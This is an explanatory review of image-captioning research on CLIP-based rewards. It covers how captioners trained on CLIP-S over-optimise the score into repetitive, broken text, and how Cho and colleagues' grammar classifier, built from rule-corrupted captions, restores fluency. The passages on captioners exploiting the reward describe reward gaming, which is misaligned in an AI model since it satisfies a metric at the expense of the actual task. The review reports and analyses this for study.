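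CIDEr fell almost to zero with all three encoders, but this overstates how much content the captions lost, because CIDEr depends heavily on phrasing and length. The language broke down in every case, while the loss of content varied. SPICE rose slightly with RN50, fell by a tenth with ViT-B/32 and fell by a third with ViT-L/14.

This looks like over-optimisation, because the measured reward rose while the captions became much harder to read. Moratelli and colleagues write that the captioner began to exploit the score within a few steps. But they did not collect human ratings during training, so their results cannot show when quality peaked.

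They also report a version of CLIP-S that also compares the caption with the references, using CLIP's text encoder. With ViT-B/32, this score fell from 0.804 to 0.778 even though ordinary CLIP-S rose. The captions had therefore moved away from human captions even by CLIP's own measure of text similarity. This fits Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that the text vectors contain information the image-text comparison loses.

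Noisy text in CLIP's web training data could be part of the problem, so Moratelli and colleagues also tried PAC-S, a similar score from a version of CLIP trained further on cleaner captions. With ViT-B/32, it reduced repetition to 5.1 words per caption and gave a CIDEr of 40.7. This was a clear improvement, but one caption still described sheep "in the background of the background area area of a country". *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024), which develops an improved version of PAC-S, reports grammar measures alongside the usual scores, on the grounds that they are crucial when a captioner optimises a CLIP-based score directly.

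### Keeping CIDEr in the reward

The simplest remedy is to add CIDEr back to the reward, since repeated words and stray endings match few phrases in the references. Cho and colleagues tried this before adding their grammar score. Their mixed reward of CIDEr and CLIP-S gave a CIDEr score of 124.6, almost the same as the 124.9 from CIDEr alone. But R@1 rose only from 20.9% to 24.4%, compared with 42.5% for CLIP-S alone.

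Li and colleagues varied the weights in a similar mixture. Their L-CLIPScore uses the same formula as CLIP-S but gets its vectors from a compressed copy of CLIP about a third of the size. Their equation multiplies CIDEr by the weight α, but in their text and results α = 0 means CIDEr alone and α = 1 means L-CLIPScore alone. The table follows the results, so a higher α means more L-CLIPScore. The last column gives the rise in L-CLIPScore as a share of the rise when L-CLIPScore is the only reward.

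| Weight on L-CLIPScore (α) | CIDEr | L-CLIPScore (× 100) | Share of similarity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114.5 | 76.3 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 116.2 | 77.3 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 115.3 | 77.4 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 116.7 | 78.0 | 28% |
| 1.0 | 47.2 | 82.3 | 100% |

Every mixture avoided the collapse and scored slightly higher on CIDEr than using CIDEr alone as the reward, but even the best kept less than a third of the similarity gain. The evidence for fluency is indirect, because Li and colleagues relied on overlap scores and sample captions and did not count repetitions or ask people to rate the text. Small differences between mixtures also mean little, because the equal mixture has a CIDEr score of 115.3 in the sweep and 118.7 in another comparison, where Li and colleagues describe the mixture as equivalent.

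The mixtures may have gained so little because captions tend to differ more in CIDEr than in L-CLIPScore. Suppose a correct detail raises L-CLIPScore by 0.03 but lowers CIDEr by 0.20 because no reference mentions it. With a weight of 0.7 on L-CLIPScore, the reward changes by 0.7 × 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.20 = −0.039, so training discourages the detail. With these invented numbers, the reward would favor the detail only at weights above 0.87. Li and colleagues tested no weights between 0.7 and 1.0, where CIDEr drops from 116.7 to 47.2, so a better compromise may exist in that range.

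They also tried a reward without CIDEr that combined L-CLIPScore with the caption's similarity to the references, again measured with the compressed CLIP. The model trained on it scored 82.2 on L-CLIPScore, almost as high as with L-CLIPScore alone, and 79.1 on CIDEr, up from 47.2 with L-CLIPScore alone. Comparing captions with the references thus restored some of the human phrasing, although CIDEr remained well below its level in the mixtures.

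Both remedies require reference captions for every training image, which Cho and colleagues wanted to avoid. CIDEr also gives no credit for anything that no reference contains, whether it is a correct detail or a stray "stance", so it cannot reward one and penalise the other.

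## Five ways to corrupt a caption, and the classifier trained on them, 2022

Cho and colleagues wanted a score that would penalise broken sentences but not correct details, so they damaged reference captions with a short program and trained a classifier to tell the damaged captions from the originals. This meant they did not have to pay people to label captions as grammatical or ungrammatical.

### Earlier uses of damaged sentences

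Researchers had been making bad sentences out of good ones since at least 2005. Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, wanted a program to learn which words are nouns, verbs and so on from text that nobody had labelled. They gave it a dictionary of the roles each word could play and trained it to prefer every real sentence to slightly altered copies of that sentence. With N(xᵢ) for the set containing sentence xᵢ and its altered copies, training maximises

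∏ᵢ p(X = xᵢ | X ∈ N(xᵢ))

The model therefore raises the probability of a real sentence relative to its altered copies rather than to all other sentences. Nobody has marked the copies as wrong, but the writer could have written any of them and chose the original.

Smith and Eisner give the example "natural language is a delicate thing". Exchanging any two neighbouring words spoils the sentence, but removing one word spoils it in only four of six cases, because it still works without "natural" or without "delicate". In experiments, a program trained on 96,000 words with exchanged neighbours correctly tagged 74.7% of the words that could play more than one role. With single deletions it managed 59.9%, slightly less than the 60.9% of a standard method that used no altered sentences. Their explanation was that a deletion "often does very little damage", so there is little to learn from it.

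Okanohara and Tsujii (2007), in *A Discriminative Language Model with Pseudo-Negative Samples*, trained a classifier to separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. They generated the incorrect sentences with a trigram model, which picks each word based on the previous two, instead of damaging real sentences. The results make sense for a few words at a time, as in "the rules of the game as a whole, and elements of decoration". A native English speaker who labelled a sample accepted every real sentence and rejected all but one of the generated ones. Two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, could not be used to separate the two kinds, because they found a structure for every sentence except one, which was real. The best classifier was right 74% of the time. Okanohara and Tsujii acknowledged that it might miss errors that a trigram model doesn't make, and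 the same risk applies to any classifier trained on artificial errors.

Guan and Huang (2020) tried to reduce that risk by studying real errors before creating artificial ones for *UNION*, their score for machine-written stories. Their annotators went through 381 unreasonable stories of this kind and found repeated plots in 44%, unrelated events in 56% and conflicting logic in 68%. To match these faults, Guan and Huang repeated phrases or sentences, replaced keywords (with their opposites where possible), reordered sentences, and added or removed "not". About three-quarters of the bad stories had more than one kind of fault, so half of the artificial ones combined two or more corruptions.

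They also retrained the score with one corruption missing at a time, and it mostly learned to detect the faults it was trained on. When repetition was left out of the training data, the score's correlation with human judgement on a set containing repetitive stories fell from 0.69 to 0.47, while the correlations for the other three kinds of fault changed by 6% or less. The test sets were small (43 stories in this case), and the pattern was less clear for other corruptions. For example, leaving out the altered negations lowered the correlation more on chaotic stories than on illogical ones.

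Guan and Huang avoided using machine-written stories as negatives because a classifier can learn the quirks of the models that generated them. A classifier they trained on such negatives for comparison correlated with human judgement at only 0.04, against 0.37 for their own score.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *UMIC*, brought the method to captions. Three of the five authors, Seunghyun Yoon, Franck Dernoncourt and Trung Bui, went on to work with Cho. They looked at the 100 lowest-rated captions in each of two datasets and found three main faults: a wrong keyword, no connection with the image, and bad grammar. For each reference caption they made four negatives:

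- a caption with some nouns, verbs or adjectives replaced by others of the same type
- a caption from another image, often a similar one
- a caption with words repeated or removed
- a caption with its words in a different order

Their model takes the image and the caption together and gives a score S. Training lowers the loss

max(0, 0.2 − (S(I, c) − S(I, c′)))

where c is the reference and c′ a negative. The loss is zero once the reference is ahead by 0.2. This training improved agreement with human judgement on all four of their test sets, but not by much. On captions from recent models, the rank correlation rose from 0.299 to 0.328, compared with 0.307 for CIDEr.

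### The five operations

Cho and colleagues' paper includes the code that generates their negative captions. The code splits a reference caption into words, applies one of five operations, chosen with equal probability, and rejoins the words. The table applies each operation to "a small black dog standing over a plate of food", one of the COCO references the paper reproduces. The random choices in the table are invented.

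| Operation | What the program does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Copies a phrase of one to three words and inserts it one to three times, each time at a random position | a small over a black dog standing over a plate of food over a |
| Remove | Deletes a phrase of one to three words | a small black dog a plate of food |
| Insert | Adds one to three random words from a vocabulary list | a small lamp black dog standing over a plate seven of food |
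| Swap | Replaces one to three words with random words from the list | a small black harbour standing tennis a plate of food |
| Shuffle | Puts all the words in a random order | plate a standing food small of a dog over black |

The "swap" operation replaces a word in the caption with one drawn from the vocabulary list, drawing again if the two are the same. Its name is misleading, because no operation is designed to exchange two words of the caption and leave the rest alone. A caption such as "a small black plate standing over a dog of food" could appear only by a rare coincidence, if a swap happened to draw "plate" and "dog" for the right places or a shuffle happened to move only those two words.

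A repeated phrase rarely ends up next to the original. If the program copies one word into a ten-word caption, it can put the copy in 11 places, and only two produce a doubled word such as "plate plate". The other nine separate the copy from the original, as in "a small black dog standing plate over a plate of food". A repeat adds four words on average and can add up to nine, which would nearly double the length of this caption.

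Inserted words always go in front of an existing word, so the last word of the caption stays last. The program picks each entry in the vocabulary list with equal probability, so an obscure noun is as likely to appear as "the".

The published listing can't be exactly the code that Cho and colleagues ran, because the line that calls the swap operation has a stray bracket that would stop the program. Nothing else suggests that the two differ.

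### Correct captions with the wrong label

The program labels every caption it produces as bad without checking it. The most obvious mislabels come from removing words. There are 27 ways to remove one, two or three neighbouring words from the dog caption, and six of them leave a good caption that is still true of the photograph: removing "small", "black", "small black", "standing", "of food" or "a plate of". The program picks the length of the phrase first, so the chance that it makes one of these six removals is 22%.

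The figure rises to 33% if a caption may begin without its article. COCO's annotators sometimes left the article out, as in another reference caption for the same photograph, which begins "Shaggy dog gets dinner". Smith and Eisner's sentence about natural language gives a similar result, one deletion in three.

Swaps cause a different problem. If "cat" replaces "dog", the caption is grammatical but may be false, which can't be detected from the text alone. If "harbour" replaces "dog", the caption is still strictly grammatical, but nobody would write it. A classifier can learn to recognise the second case, though what it learns is closer to common sense than to grammar. The grammar score therefore partly measures how much a caption resembles the ones people wrote for COCO. An insertion can be harmless too, as in "a small hairy black dog".

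The earlier methods were less vulnerable to such mistakes because they made relative comparisons. Smith and Eisner only moved probability from the altered sentences to the original, without treating the altered ones as definitely wrong. Lee, Yoon and colleagues required the original to score 0.2 more than its damaged copy, so a good copy could still get a high score. Cho and colleagues instead train their classifier to output 0 for every negative, including "a black dog standing over a plate of food".

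### Artificial errors and real ones

Guan and Huang, like the UMIC team, chose their corruptions after studying bad output. Cho and colleagues do not describe a similar study, though they mention repeated words as a typical fault of captioners trained on CLIP-S. Readers can use their examples of such captions to check how well the five operations match the faults these captioners produce.

One of these captions, for the photograph of the small black dog, begins with "black black dog" and ends with "pasta and pasta on a wooden floor plate position position position". Another, of boats on a lake, ends with "mountain horizon horizon area horizon ear motion". The repeat operation produces doubled words like these, though it usually puts the copies further apart. The operations don't match the run of nouns at the end as well, because insert never adds anything after the last word, and repeat can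 put "position" there only if the word is already in the caption. The closest match would be a swap that happened to replace an unnecessary last word, turning "a plate of food outside" into "a plate of food stance".

Several of the real captions also combine faults, while each artificial one has undergone a single operation. The real captions tend to start well and go wrong later. One begins "Older adult male riding a bicycle", which is ordinary English apart from a missing article. A complete shuffle resembles none of the published captions, so the shuffled fifth of the negatives may teach the classifier to recognise a fault that the captioner wasn't making. Removal is fairly close to one real fault, because some real captions stop in the middle and about one removal in nine takes off the end of a ten-word caption.

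An exact match may not be necessary. Inserted and swapped words often leave unrelated nouns side by side in the middle of a caption, and a classifier that learned to score these low might score them low at the end too. The captions Cho and colleagues published from their combined reward no longer end in "motion" or "stance", which suggests that this happened.

### What a classifier learns from rule-made captions

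Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that captions altered by a simple rule are easy to recognise. They studied tests in which a model is given an image and has to choose between a correct caption and altered versions. They ran these tests on two models that were given only the captions. One was a grammar model trained on sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, the kind of data that Laban and colleagues had recommended for summaries. The other, Vera, estimates whether a statement is plausible. On nine of the ten tests, one of these text-only models beat all 17 versions of CLIP.

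The grammar model did best on word order. When shown a COCO caption and four rearrangements of it, the model picked the original 74% of the time, compared with 13% to 45% for the CLIP models. It was much weaker when the change left the grammar intact. On a test with swapped attributes, it scored 58%, where chance is 50%, and Vera scored 83%. Grammar and plausibility are therefore separate signals, and Cho and colleagues' negative captions include errors of both kinds.

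Hsieh and colleagues then studied what models learn from such captions by training CLIP further on COCO, adding one type of rule-made negative at a time. They tested it on rule-made captions and on a new set of fluent ones. To make the fluent set, they asked ChatGPT for grammatical, sensible alterations, checked by hand that each was false, and kept a selection on which the two text-only models did no better than guessing. In the table, "exchanged" means that two words or phrases in the caption have traded places, which Hsieh and colleagues call a swap. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model chose the correct caption.

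| Negatives in training | Exchanged, rule-made | Shuffled, rule-made | Negated, rule-made | Exchanged, fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 63.0 | 61.2 | 70.8 |
| Replaced words | 90.0 | 88.2 | 85.1 | 74.9 |
| Exchanged words | 94.5 | 87.0 | 77.6 | 76.2 |
| Added "no" or "not" | 68.9 | 64.3 | 99.5 | 70.3 |

Training on swapped words raised accuracy by 26 points on swaps made by the same rule, but by only 5 points on fluent ones. People got 99.5% of the fluent ones right. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned to detect the traces left by the rule. The clearest case is training on negated captions, which produced an almost perfect score on those captions and almost no change elsewhere, presumably because the model only had to detect "no" and "not".

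The table also gives some support to Cho and colleagues' approach, since it shows that learning to recognise one kind of broken sentence can help with another. Models trained on replaced words improved by 25 points on shuffled captions, although they had seen none in training.

A grammar classifier should be able to identify the bad caption from the text alone, because a fluent but false negative would teach it nothing about grammar. But it may rely on traces unrelated to grammar, and Cho and colleagues' program introduces two likely candidates. Repeated phrases make a fifth of the negatives longer, by four words on average, so the classifier could learn to penalize long captions. Words drawn evenly from a vocabulary list are mostly rarer than the words people use in captions, so it could also learn to penalize rare words. Either habit would lower the scores of correct, detailed captions,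 which the CLIP reward was meant to encourage.

Cho and colleagues don't report a test for either problem, or the classifier's accuracy on captions it had not seen. Earlier work had found ways to reduce the second problem. Guan and Huang drew random replacement keywords in proportion to their frequency, and Lee, Yoon and colleagues replaced words only with others of the same part of speech. Cho and colleagues suggested improving the negatives with outside data on grammar and more linguistic expertise.

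### The classifier and its loss

The classifier starts from the vector f(c) that CLIP's text encoder produces for a caption c. Cho and colleagues add a "grammar head", a small network with two layers:

g(c) = σ( w₂ · φ(W₁ f(c) + b₁) + b₂ )

W₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂ are adjustable weights, φ is a simple nonlinear function, and σ (the sigmoid) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Strictly, g(c) is the probability that the caption is a reference rather than a product of the five operations, though Cho and colleagues describe it as the probability that the caption is grammatically correct.

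They train it with binary cross-entropy, where the label y is 1 for a reference and 0 for a negative:

L_grammar = − y log g(c) − (1 − y) log(1 − g(c))

The paper prints only the first term of the loss. This must be an abbreviation, because that term is zero for every negative caption, and a classifier trained on it alone could reach a loss of zero by giving every caption a score of 1. With both terms, a reference with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and a negative with the same score has a loss of 2.30. Lowering the negative's score to 0.2 reduces its loss to 0.22.

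The loss also makes it possible to estimate how much harm the wrong labels do. Let p(c) be how often a caption occurs among the references and q(c) how often it occurs among the negatives, with equal numbers of both in training. The average loss for that caption is proportional to −p log g − q log(1 − g). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best score:

g*(c) = p(c) / ( p(c) + q(c) )

Suppose 22% of removals leave a good caption, as with the dog. Removals are a fifth of all negatives, so about 4% of the negatives are good captions. If these captions resemble the references overall, the best score for an ordinary well-formed caption falls from 1 to 1/1.04, or 0.96. Even if harmless swaps and insertions raised the share to 10%, the score would be 0.91. Wrong labels spread evenly over all kinds of captions therefore do little damage.

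Uneven differences matter more. Suppose 18-word captions make up 1% of the references and 3% of the negatives, because the repeat operation produces so many long ones. A classifier that looked only at length would give them all 0.25, whether or not they were well formed. The real classifier has much more information than length, but the formula shows how a trace of the program could lower the score of a good caption.

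#### Training with the image encoder frozen

Cho and colleagues train the grammar head and the text encoder together on the sum of two losses:

L = L_CLIP + L_grammar

L_CLIP is CLIP's original loss for matching captions with images. Both losses update the text encoder, but only the grammar loss updates the grammar head. The image encoder stays frozen. The conference version of the paper mentions only the CLIP loss at this point, but that loss could not have trained the grammar head because it doesn't involve it, so the sum given in the revised version must be right.

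Each part has a plausible purpose, although Cho and colleagues do not test them separately. Changing the text encoder lets its vectors carry more information about word order than CLIP's original training required. The CLIP loss keeps information about the caption's content in those vectors. Without it, the encoder could improve the grammar score by discarding that information, since telling a dog from a bus is little help in judging grammar. The frozen image vectors give the caption vectors fixed points to stay close to.

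Yuksekgonul and colleagues' further training of CLIP suggests that the two aims are compatible. However, they used altered captions as wrong answers for an image, while Cho and colleagues describe using negatives only for the grammar loss.

Training the classifier also changes the text encoder, and the captioner's reward appears to use this changed encoder for CLIP-S as well. If so, any improvement in the captions could come partly from the change in the semantic reward and not only from the added grammar score.

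Once trained, the classifier scores captions without references. It still depends on them indirectly, because every positive training example is a reference caption and every negative is a corrupted one. It has therefore learned the style of COCO's annotators, who typically wrote one short, plain sentence.

### Judging a caption without its image

The grammar head receives only the caption's vector, so g(c) does not depend on the image. "A small black cat standing over a plate of food" should score about as well as the caption with the dog, and its score would be the same if the photograph showed a bus.

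UMIC does take the image into account, which helps in an example from Lee, Yoon and colleagues. For a photograph of two giraffes, a captioner wrote "three giraffes standing in a field of grass". Human raters gave this caption 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model gave it 0.77 before being trained on negative captions and 0.35 afterwards. But using the image can also introduce errors. People gave "A man swinging a baseball bat at a ball" 0.45, but UMIC gave it only 0.09 because the object detector had missed the bat.

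Leaving the image out protects the grammar score from mistakes like that and from CLIP's misjudgements of images. But it also means that only CLIP-S measures accuracy, and CLIP-S is weak at telling who is doing what to whom. On reversals such as the horse and the grass, CLIP did little better than guessing. Without seeing the image, Hsieh and colleagues' grammar model chose correctly 60% of the time, and Vera 62%. Some reversals are absurd enough to recognise from the text, but "a man chasing a dog" and "a dog chasing a man" are both fluent and plausible, so a grammar score does not reward the true one over the other.

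## The grammar score inside the reward, its gains and its costs

Cho and colleagues added the grammar score to CLIP-S and trained a captioner on the sum. Its captions were readable again and still identified their images far better than a CIDEr-trained model's captions did, although some of the new captions were fluent but wrong. Other researchers later tested the released models and filled some gaps in the original experiments.

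All of this work used small captioners, which large vision-language models have since outperformed. In *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026), the weakest of the large models scored 21% higher than Show and Tell, an early small captioner. The 2022 results are therefore evidence about the grammar term but a poor guide to how well current models caption images.

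### How the two scores combine

The combined reward is

R(I, c) = 2 × CLIP-S(I, c) + g(c)

Training compares a caption from beam search with the greedy caption for the same image, so only the difference between their rewards matters:

ΔR = 2 × ΔCLIP-S + Δg

The table uses invented scores to show how this works for the photograph of the small black dog. The first row is the greedy caption, and the other two are captions that beam search might find.

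| Caption | CLIP-S | g | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| a black dog sitting next to a plate of food | 0.76 | 0.97 | 2.49 |
| black black dog with pasta plate position | 0.86 | 0.10 | 1.82 |
| a black dog next to a plate of food on the floor | 0.79 | 0.96 | 2.54 |

With CLIP-S as the only reward, both alternatives score higher than the greedy caption, and the broken one scores highest. With the combined reward, the broken caption scores 0.67 below the greedy caption, so training makes it less probable. The well-formed caption with the extra detail still scores 0.05 above the greedy caption, so training makes it more probable.

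The same calculation works for averages. The captioner trained on CLIP-S alone had an average CLIP-S of 0.860, and the one trained on the combined reward had 0.793. The fall of 0.067 lowers the reward by 2 × 0.067 = 0.134, so the average grammar score would have to rise by 0.134 to offset it. This is only an illustration, because Cho and colleagues measured the reported CLIP-S with a standard version of CLIP but trained the second captioner with the version whose text encoder they had changed. They also don't report the average grammar score of either captioner.

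With CLIP-S weighted by 2, the grammar score still strongly influences the combined reward. Training on CLIP-S alone raised the average CLIP-S from 0.758, its level after imitation, to 0.860. That gain of 0.102 would add 0.204 to the combined reward, so a drop of more than 0.204 in the grammar score would outweigh it. A caption with a grammar score near 0 could beat one with a score near 1 only if its CLIP-S were about 0.5 higher, a large gap on a scale that in practice runs from 0 to 1.

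### Where the grammar score stops steering

The grammar score g has much less influence once both captions are good enough for the classifier, because the sigmoid that produces g flattens out at both ends. The table shows how g changes when a fault in a caption lowers z, the input to the sigmoid, by 1.

| z falls | g falls | Cost in reward | Gain in CLIP-S that pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 0 | from 0.731 to 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.116 |
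| from 3 to 2 | from 0.953 to 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| from 5 to 4 | from 0.993 to 0.982 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

In the middle of the grammar scale, the fault lowers the reward by more than the average gain from training on CLIP-S. Near the top, one slightly more relevant word could offset it. When both captions have grammar scores close to 1, Δg is almost zero and CLIP-S determines which one gets the higher reward.

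Training probably begins in this state. According to the code's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, every reward run starts from a copy of the imitation-trained captioner, which already writes well-formed sentences. The grammar score would then have little effect until optimising for CLIP-S produced errors that the classifier recognises. Δg is also close to zero when both captions score near 0, so the term might do little for a captioner whose output had already become badly ungrammatical.

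The grammar score therefore penalizes only text that the classifier marks as ungrammatical. Training continues to raise CLIP-S in any other way, including through false details and filler that resembles normal English. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages departures from the earlier model even when the text is grammatical.

### Results for the five rewards

Cho and colleagues used a captioner with a CLIP ResNet-50 image encoder and a transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers. Training took less than a day on eight GPUs. They compared a model trained by imitation alone with models trained on each of four rewards, using COCO's test images. They report one run of each, having seen no meaningful variation between runs in early experiments.

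Besides CIDEr, the table includes BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, and METEOR, which penalizes different wording less. R@10 is the percentage of captions for which the retrieval model ranks the right image in its top ten.

| Training | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr | CLIP-S | R@1 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 32.5 | 27.2 | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8 | 58.0 |
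| CIDEr | 38.2 | 28.7 | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9 | 58.2 |
| CLIP-S | 6.2 | 18.7 | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5 | 82.2 |
| CIDEr + CLIP-S | 37.7 | 28.8 | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4 | 63.1 |
| CLIP-S + grammar | 16.9 | 24.9 | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8 | 75.8 |

Training with the combined reward gives scores between those of imitation and CLIP-S alone on all six measures. Training on CLIP-S alone lowered CIDEr by 99.1 points from its level after imitation, and adding the grammar term recovered 59.8 of them, or 60%. But the grammar term also removed 6.7 of the 20.7 points that CLIP-S training had added to R@1, about a third, and two thirds of the gain in CLIP-S.

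Among the other text measures, METEOR regained 73% of its loss and BLEU-4 only 41%. BLEU-4 depends on exact sequences of words, so a correct caption with an unusual phrase or an extra detail can score badly. Cho and colleagues make the same point about text measures in general. This is a plausible explanation for part of the remaining gap in CIDEr, but mistakes in the captions would also lower the score.

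Compared with adding CIDEr to the reward, adding the grammar score kept much more of the improvement in R@1 (35.8% against 24.4%).

#### Why CLIP-S fell further than R@1

The difference between the two losses suggests that some of the original gain in CLIP-S came from padding. If adding "motion stance" raises a caption's similarity to every image by 0.02, its CLIP-S rises by 0.05, but the images keep the same ranking and R@1 does not change. Removing those words would then lower CLIP-S but not R@1. Nobody has tested this directly, but this explanation is consistent with the captions produced when CLIP-S is the only reward, which end in the same few words whatever the picture shows.

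However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grammar score, because the code's instructions show that the run with the grammar term also used the retrained text encoder for CLIP-S. Training a captioner on the updated CLIP-S alone would have separated the two effects, but Cho and colleagues report no such run.

### Captions from the combined reward

Cho and colleagues publish seven captions from the combined reward, and they are much easier to read than those from CLIP-S alone. Some of the captions are shortened here.

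| Photograph | Trained on CLIP-S + grammar |
|---|---|
| Dog | a black dog sitting next to a plate of food on the wood floor |
| Elephant | a large elephant playing with a tree … with rocks behind it |
| Airport | a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal |
| Zebra | a large black and grey zebra standing together in the snowy ground … |
| Cyclist and train | a person walking on a bike next to a red passenger train … |

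The dog caption adds a correct detail to an otherwise ordinary sentence. The elephant caption gives the right number of elephants, unlike the captions from the CIDEr-trained model and the model trained on CLIP-S alone. The zebra caption mentions the snow, which the model trained on CLIP-S alone left out, and the airport caption mentions the wet ground.

However, it also puts the airplanes on the terminal. The person in the last row is "walking on a bike", and the zebra caption has a single animal standing together. The grammar classifier has no access to the image, so it could not have caught the first mistake. The other two are odd from the text alone, but all the words are common in captions and appear in a normal order. CLIP-S may not penalise them either, because the captions mention all the right objects.

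The captions also became shorter. All seven captions from CLIP-S alone are about 20 words long, which looks like the maximum length, while the seven from the combined reward have 10 to 16. Part of the benefit of the grammar term may therefore have been that the captioner learned when to end a caption. An explicit length penalty might have achieved some of this, but Cho and colleagues did not try one.

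### Finer details in FineCapEval

Cho and colleagues built FineCapEval, a test set of 1,000 images, because COCO's references leave out so many details. Half the images come from COCO and half from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images. Five native English speakers wrote a caption of at least ten words for each image, covering the background, the objects and their attributes, and the relations between objects. They also marked which words belonged to which category. The work cost $5,400, including a manual check of half the captions.

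For the overall score, they calculated CIDEr against these longer captions. For each category, they used word recall, the average share of the words in a reference phrase that also appear in the generated caption. For example, the relation phrase "parked in the front yard" gets a score of 0.6 with the caption "a car parked in front of a house", because three of its five words match.

| Training | Overall (CIDEr) | Background | Objects | Relations |
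|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 13.5 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr | 12.8 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| CLIP-S | 13.9 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| CIDEr + CLIP-S | 13.0 | 13.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| CLIP-S + grammar | 19.3 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

The combined reward scored highest on everything except objects. Its lead over the CIDEr-trained model was largest for the background (8.7 points) and smallest for objects (2.4), which Cho and colleagues attribute to COCO's references concentrating on objects. The imitation-trained model's object score of 13.0 is far below the other four and may be a misprint.

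Word recall is a lenient measure, because extra words can raise the score and wrong ones don't lower it. It also ignores word order. The published code is more lenient still, since it matches a word even inside another word. It would count "car" as present in "a boy on a carpet", and "in" as present in any caption with the word "standing". Longer captions therefore have an advantage, which helps both CLIP-based captioners against the CIDEr-trained one.

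The comparison between the combined reward and CLIP-S alone is more informative. Judging by the published examples, the combined reward produced shorter captions, yet their recall was only 0.9 points lower for objects and higher for the background and relations. Most of the words the grammar term removed can't have been useful details. The improvement for relations may come from prepositions such as "on" and "next to", which the ungrammatical captions from CLIP-S alone often lacked.

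Later tests separate coverage from precision. *CAPEval* (2026) replaces word matching with a checklist made from a human caption, and a language model marks each item as correct, wrong or not mentioned in the caption under test. A captioner that mentions many things but describes them wrongly would score well for coverage and badly for precision. FineCapEval's word recall measures only coverage.

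### Human preferences in 2022

Cho and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare captions from combined-reward training with those from imitation and from CIDEr training. They used 50 images from Conceptual Captions. For each of five criteria, ten people chose the better caption or called it a tie. The table gives the percentage of choices for the combined reward and for the alternative; the rest were ties.

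| Criterion | Combined reward against imitation | Combined reward against CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 49.0 to 41.8 | 51.0 to 30.8 |
| Background | 52.8 to 35.0 | 53.9 to 25.4 |
| Objects | 52.0 to 36.6 | 55.2 to 32.8 |
| Attributes | 57.2 to 36.8 | 55.8 to 37.2 |
| Relations | 44.6 to 44.2 | 49.2 to 39.6 |

They describe this as a strong preference on all criteria. That is fair for the comparison with CIDEr, but the overall lead over imitation is small, and those two captioners were level on relations. The overall lead corresponds to 245 choices against 209. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time, and even that figure assumes the choices were independent, although ten people judged each image.

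The workers did not rate grammar separately, and the comparison included no captions from a model trained with CLIP-S alone. The study therefore supports the combined reward but can't show how much of the preference came from the grammar term.

### What the original experiments left out

The results for the combined reward come from a single weight on the grammar term, so it is unclear whether a lower weight would have kept more detail with the same fluency, or a higher one would have removed the remaining oddities. Weights can matter a great deal, as they did when Li and colleagues mixed CIDEr and L-CLIPScore.

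Cho and colleagues also report results only for the end of training. Plotting quality after each pass through the data could have shown whether the grammar term shifted the peak in quality or only slowed the decline after it. Moratelli and colleagues later published such curves for captioners trained on CLIP-based scores alone, but not for one trained with the grammar term.

The original evidence on grammar itself consists of the seven sets of example captions and the rise in the text measures. The simplest addition would have been a human comparison between captioners with and without the term. Because the models are public, other researchers could supply some of the missing evidence, although the checkpoints preserve only each captioner's final state.

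### Repeated words and the classifier's verdicts

In their paper on training a captioner with a self-trained reward, Moratelli and colleagues counted repeated words and word pairs in the released captioners' output. The captioner trained on CLIP-S alone averaged 5.6 repeated words per caption, and the one trained with the grammar term averaged 1.5. Repeated word pairs fell from 1.54 to 0.10.

A caption such as "a dog on a beach" repeats "a", so the target isn't zero repeated words. Their imitation-trained captioner, with the same type of image encoder, averaged 1.5 repeated words and 0.11 repeated pairs. The grammar term thus brought repetition down to the normal level. It also led to slightly less repetition than their own method, Self-Cap, which averaged 2.7 repeated words without a separate grammar score.

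Shorter captions have less room for repetition, but that explains only part of the drop. If captions from CLIP-S alone were typically 20 words long, about 28% of their words were repeats. With the grammar term, captions averaged 13 words, and about 12% of their words were repeats.

The classifier apparently accepted some kinds of repetition. In their study of DiCO, a method that keeps a captioner close to its starting point, Moratelli and colleagues print twelve more captions from a model trained with the combined reward. One describes "a bunch of carrots and other carrots", another a cake "with toys and toys on the table", and a third a bottle of wine on a table "with a bottle". Each repeats a noun within an ordinary sentence structure rather than doubling it, as in "position position".

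One caption in the set does end with "area motion stance ear stance". Either the grammar term did not entirely remove such endings, or the caption came from the wrong model, since it looks just like the output from CLIP-S alone.

Captioners trained with the combined reward may also have a milder habit of overusing "large". Of the 19 captions that the two papers print for this reward, seven begin with "a large", including one that calls a miniature train in a shopping mall "a large red train driving on a busy street". The sample is small and selected, but "large" can go before almost any object without making a sentence ungrammatical, so a captioner could add it freely if it raised CLIP-S even slightly.

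#### How the classifier judged other captions

The DiCO study also provides a rare test of the classifier on captions generated by captioning models rather than by a corruption program. Moratelli and colleagues ran what appears to be the 2022 classifier on captions from their own models. For three captioners trained on CLIP-S alone, each with a different image encoder, it labelled 24.7%, 3.9% and 2.6% of the captions grammatically correct. The classifier therefore recognised most of the real broken captions, even though they differ from the artificial ones it was trained on.

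This also suggests that the grammar score could rise a lot. If the captions from Cho and colleagues' model trained with CLIP-S alone as the reward had fared as badly, the grammar term would have added far more than the 0.134 needed to offset the fall in CLIP-S.

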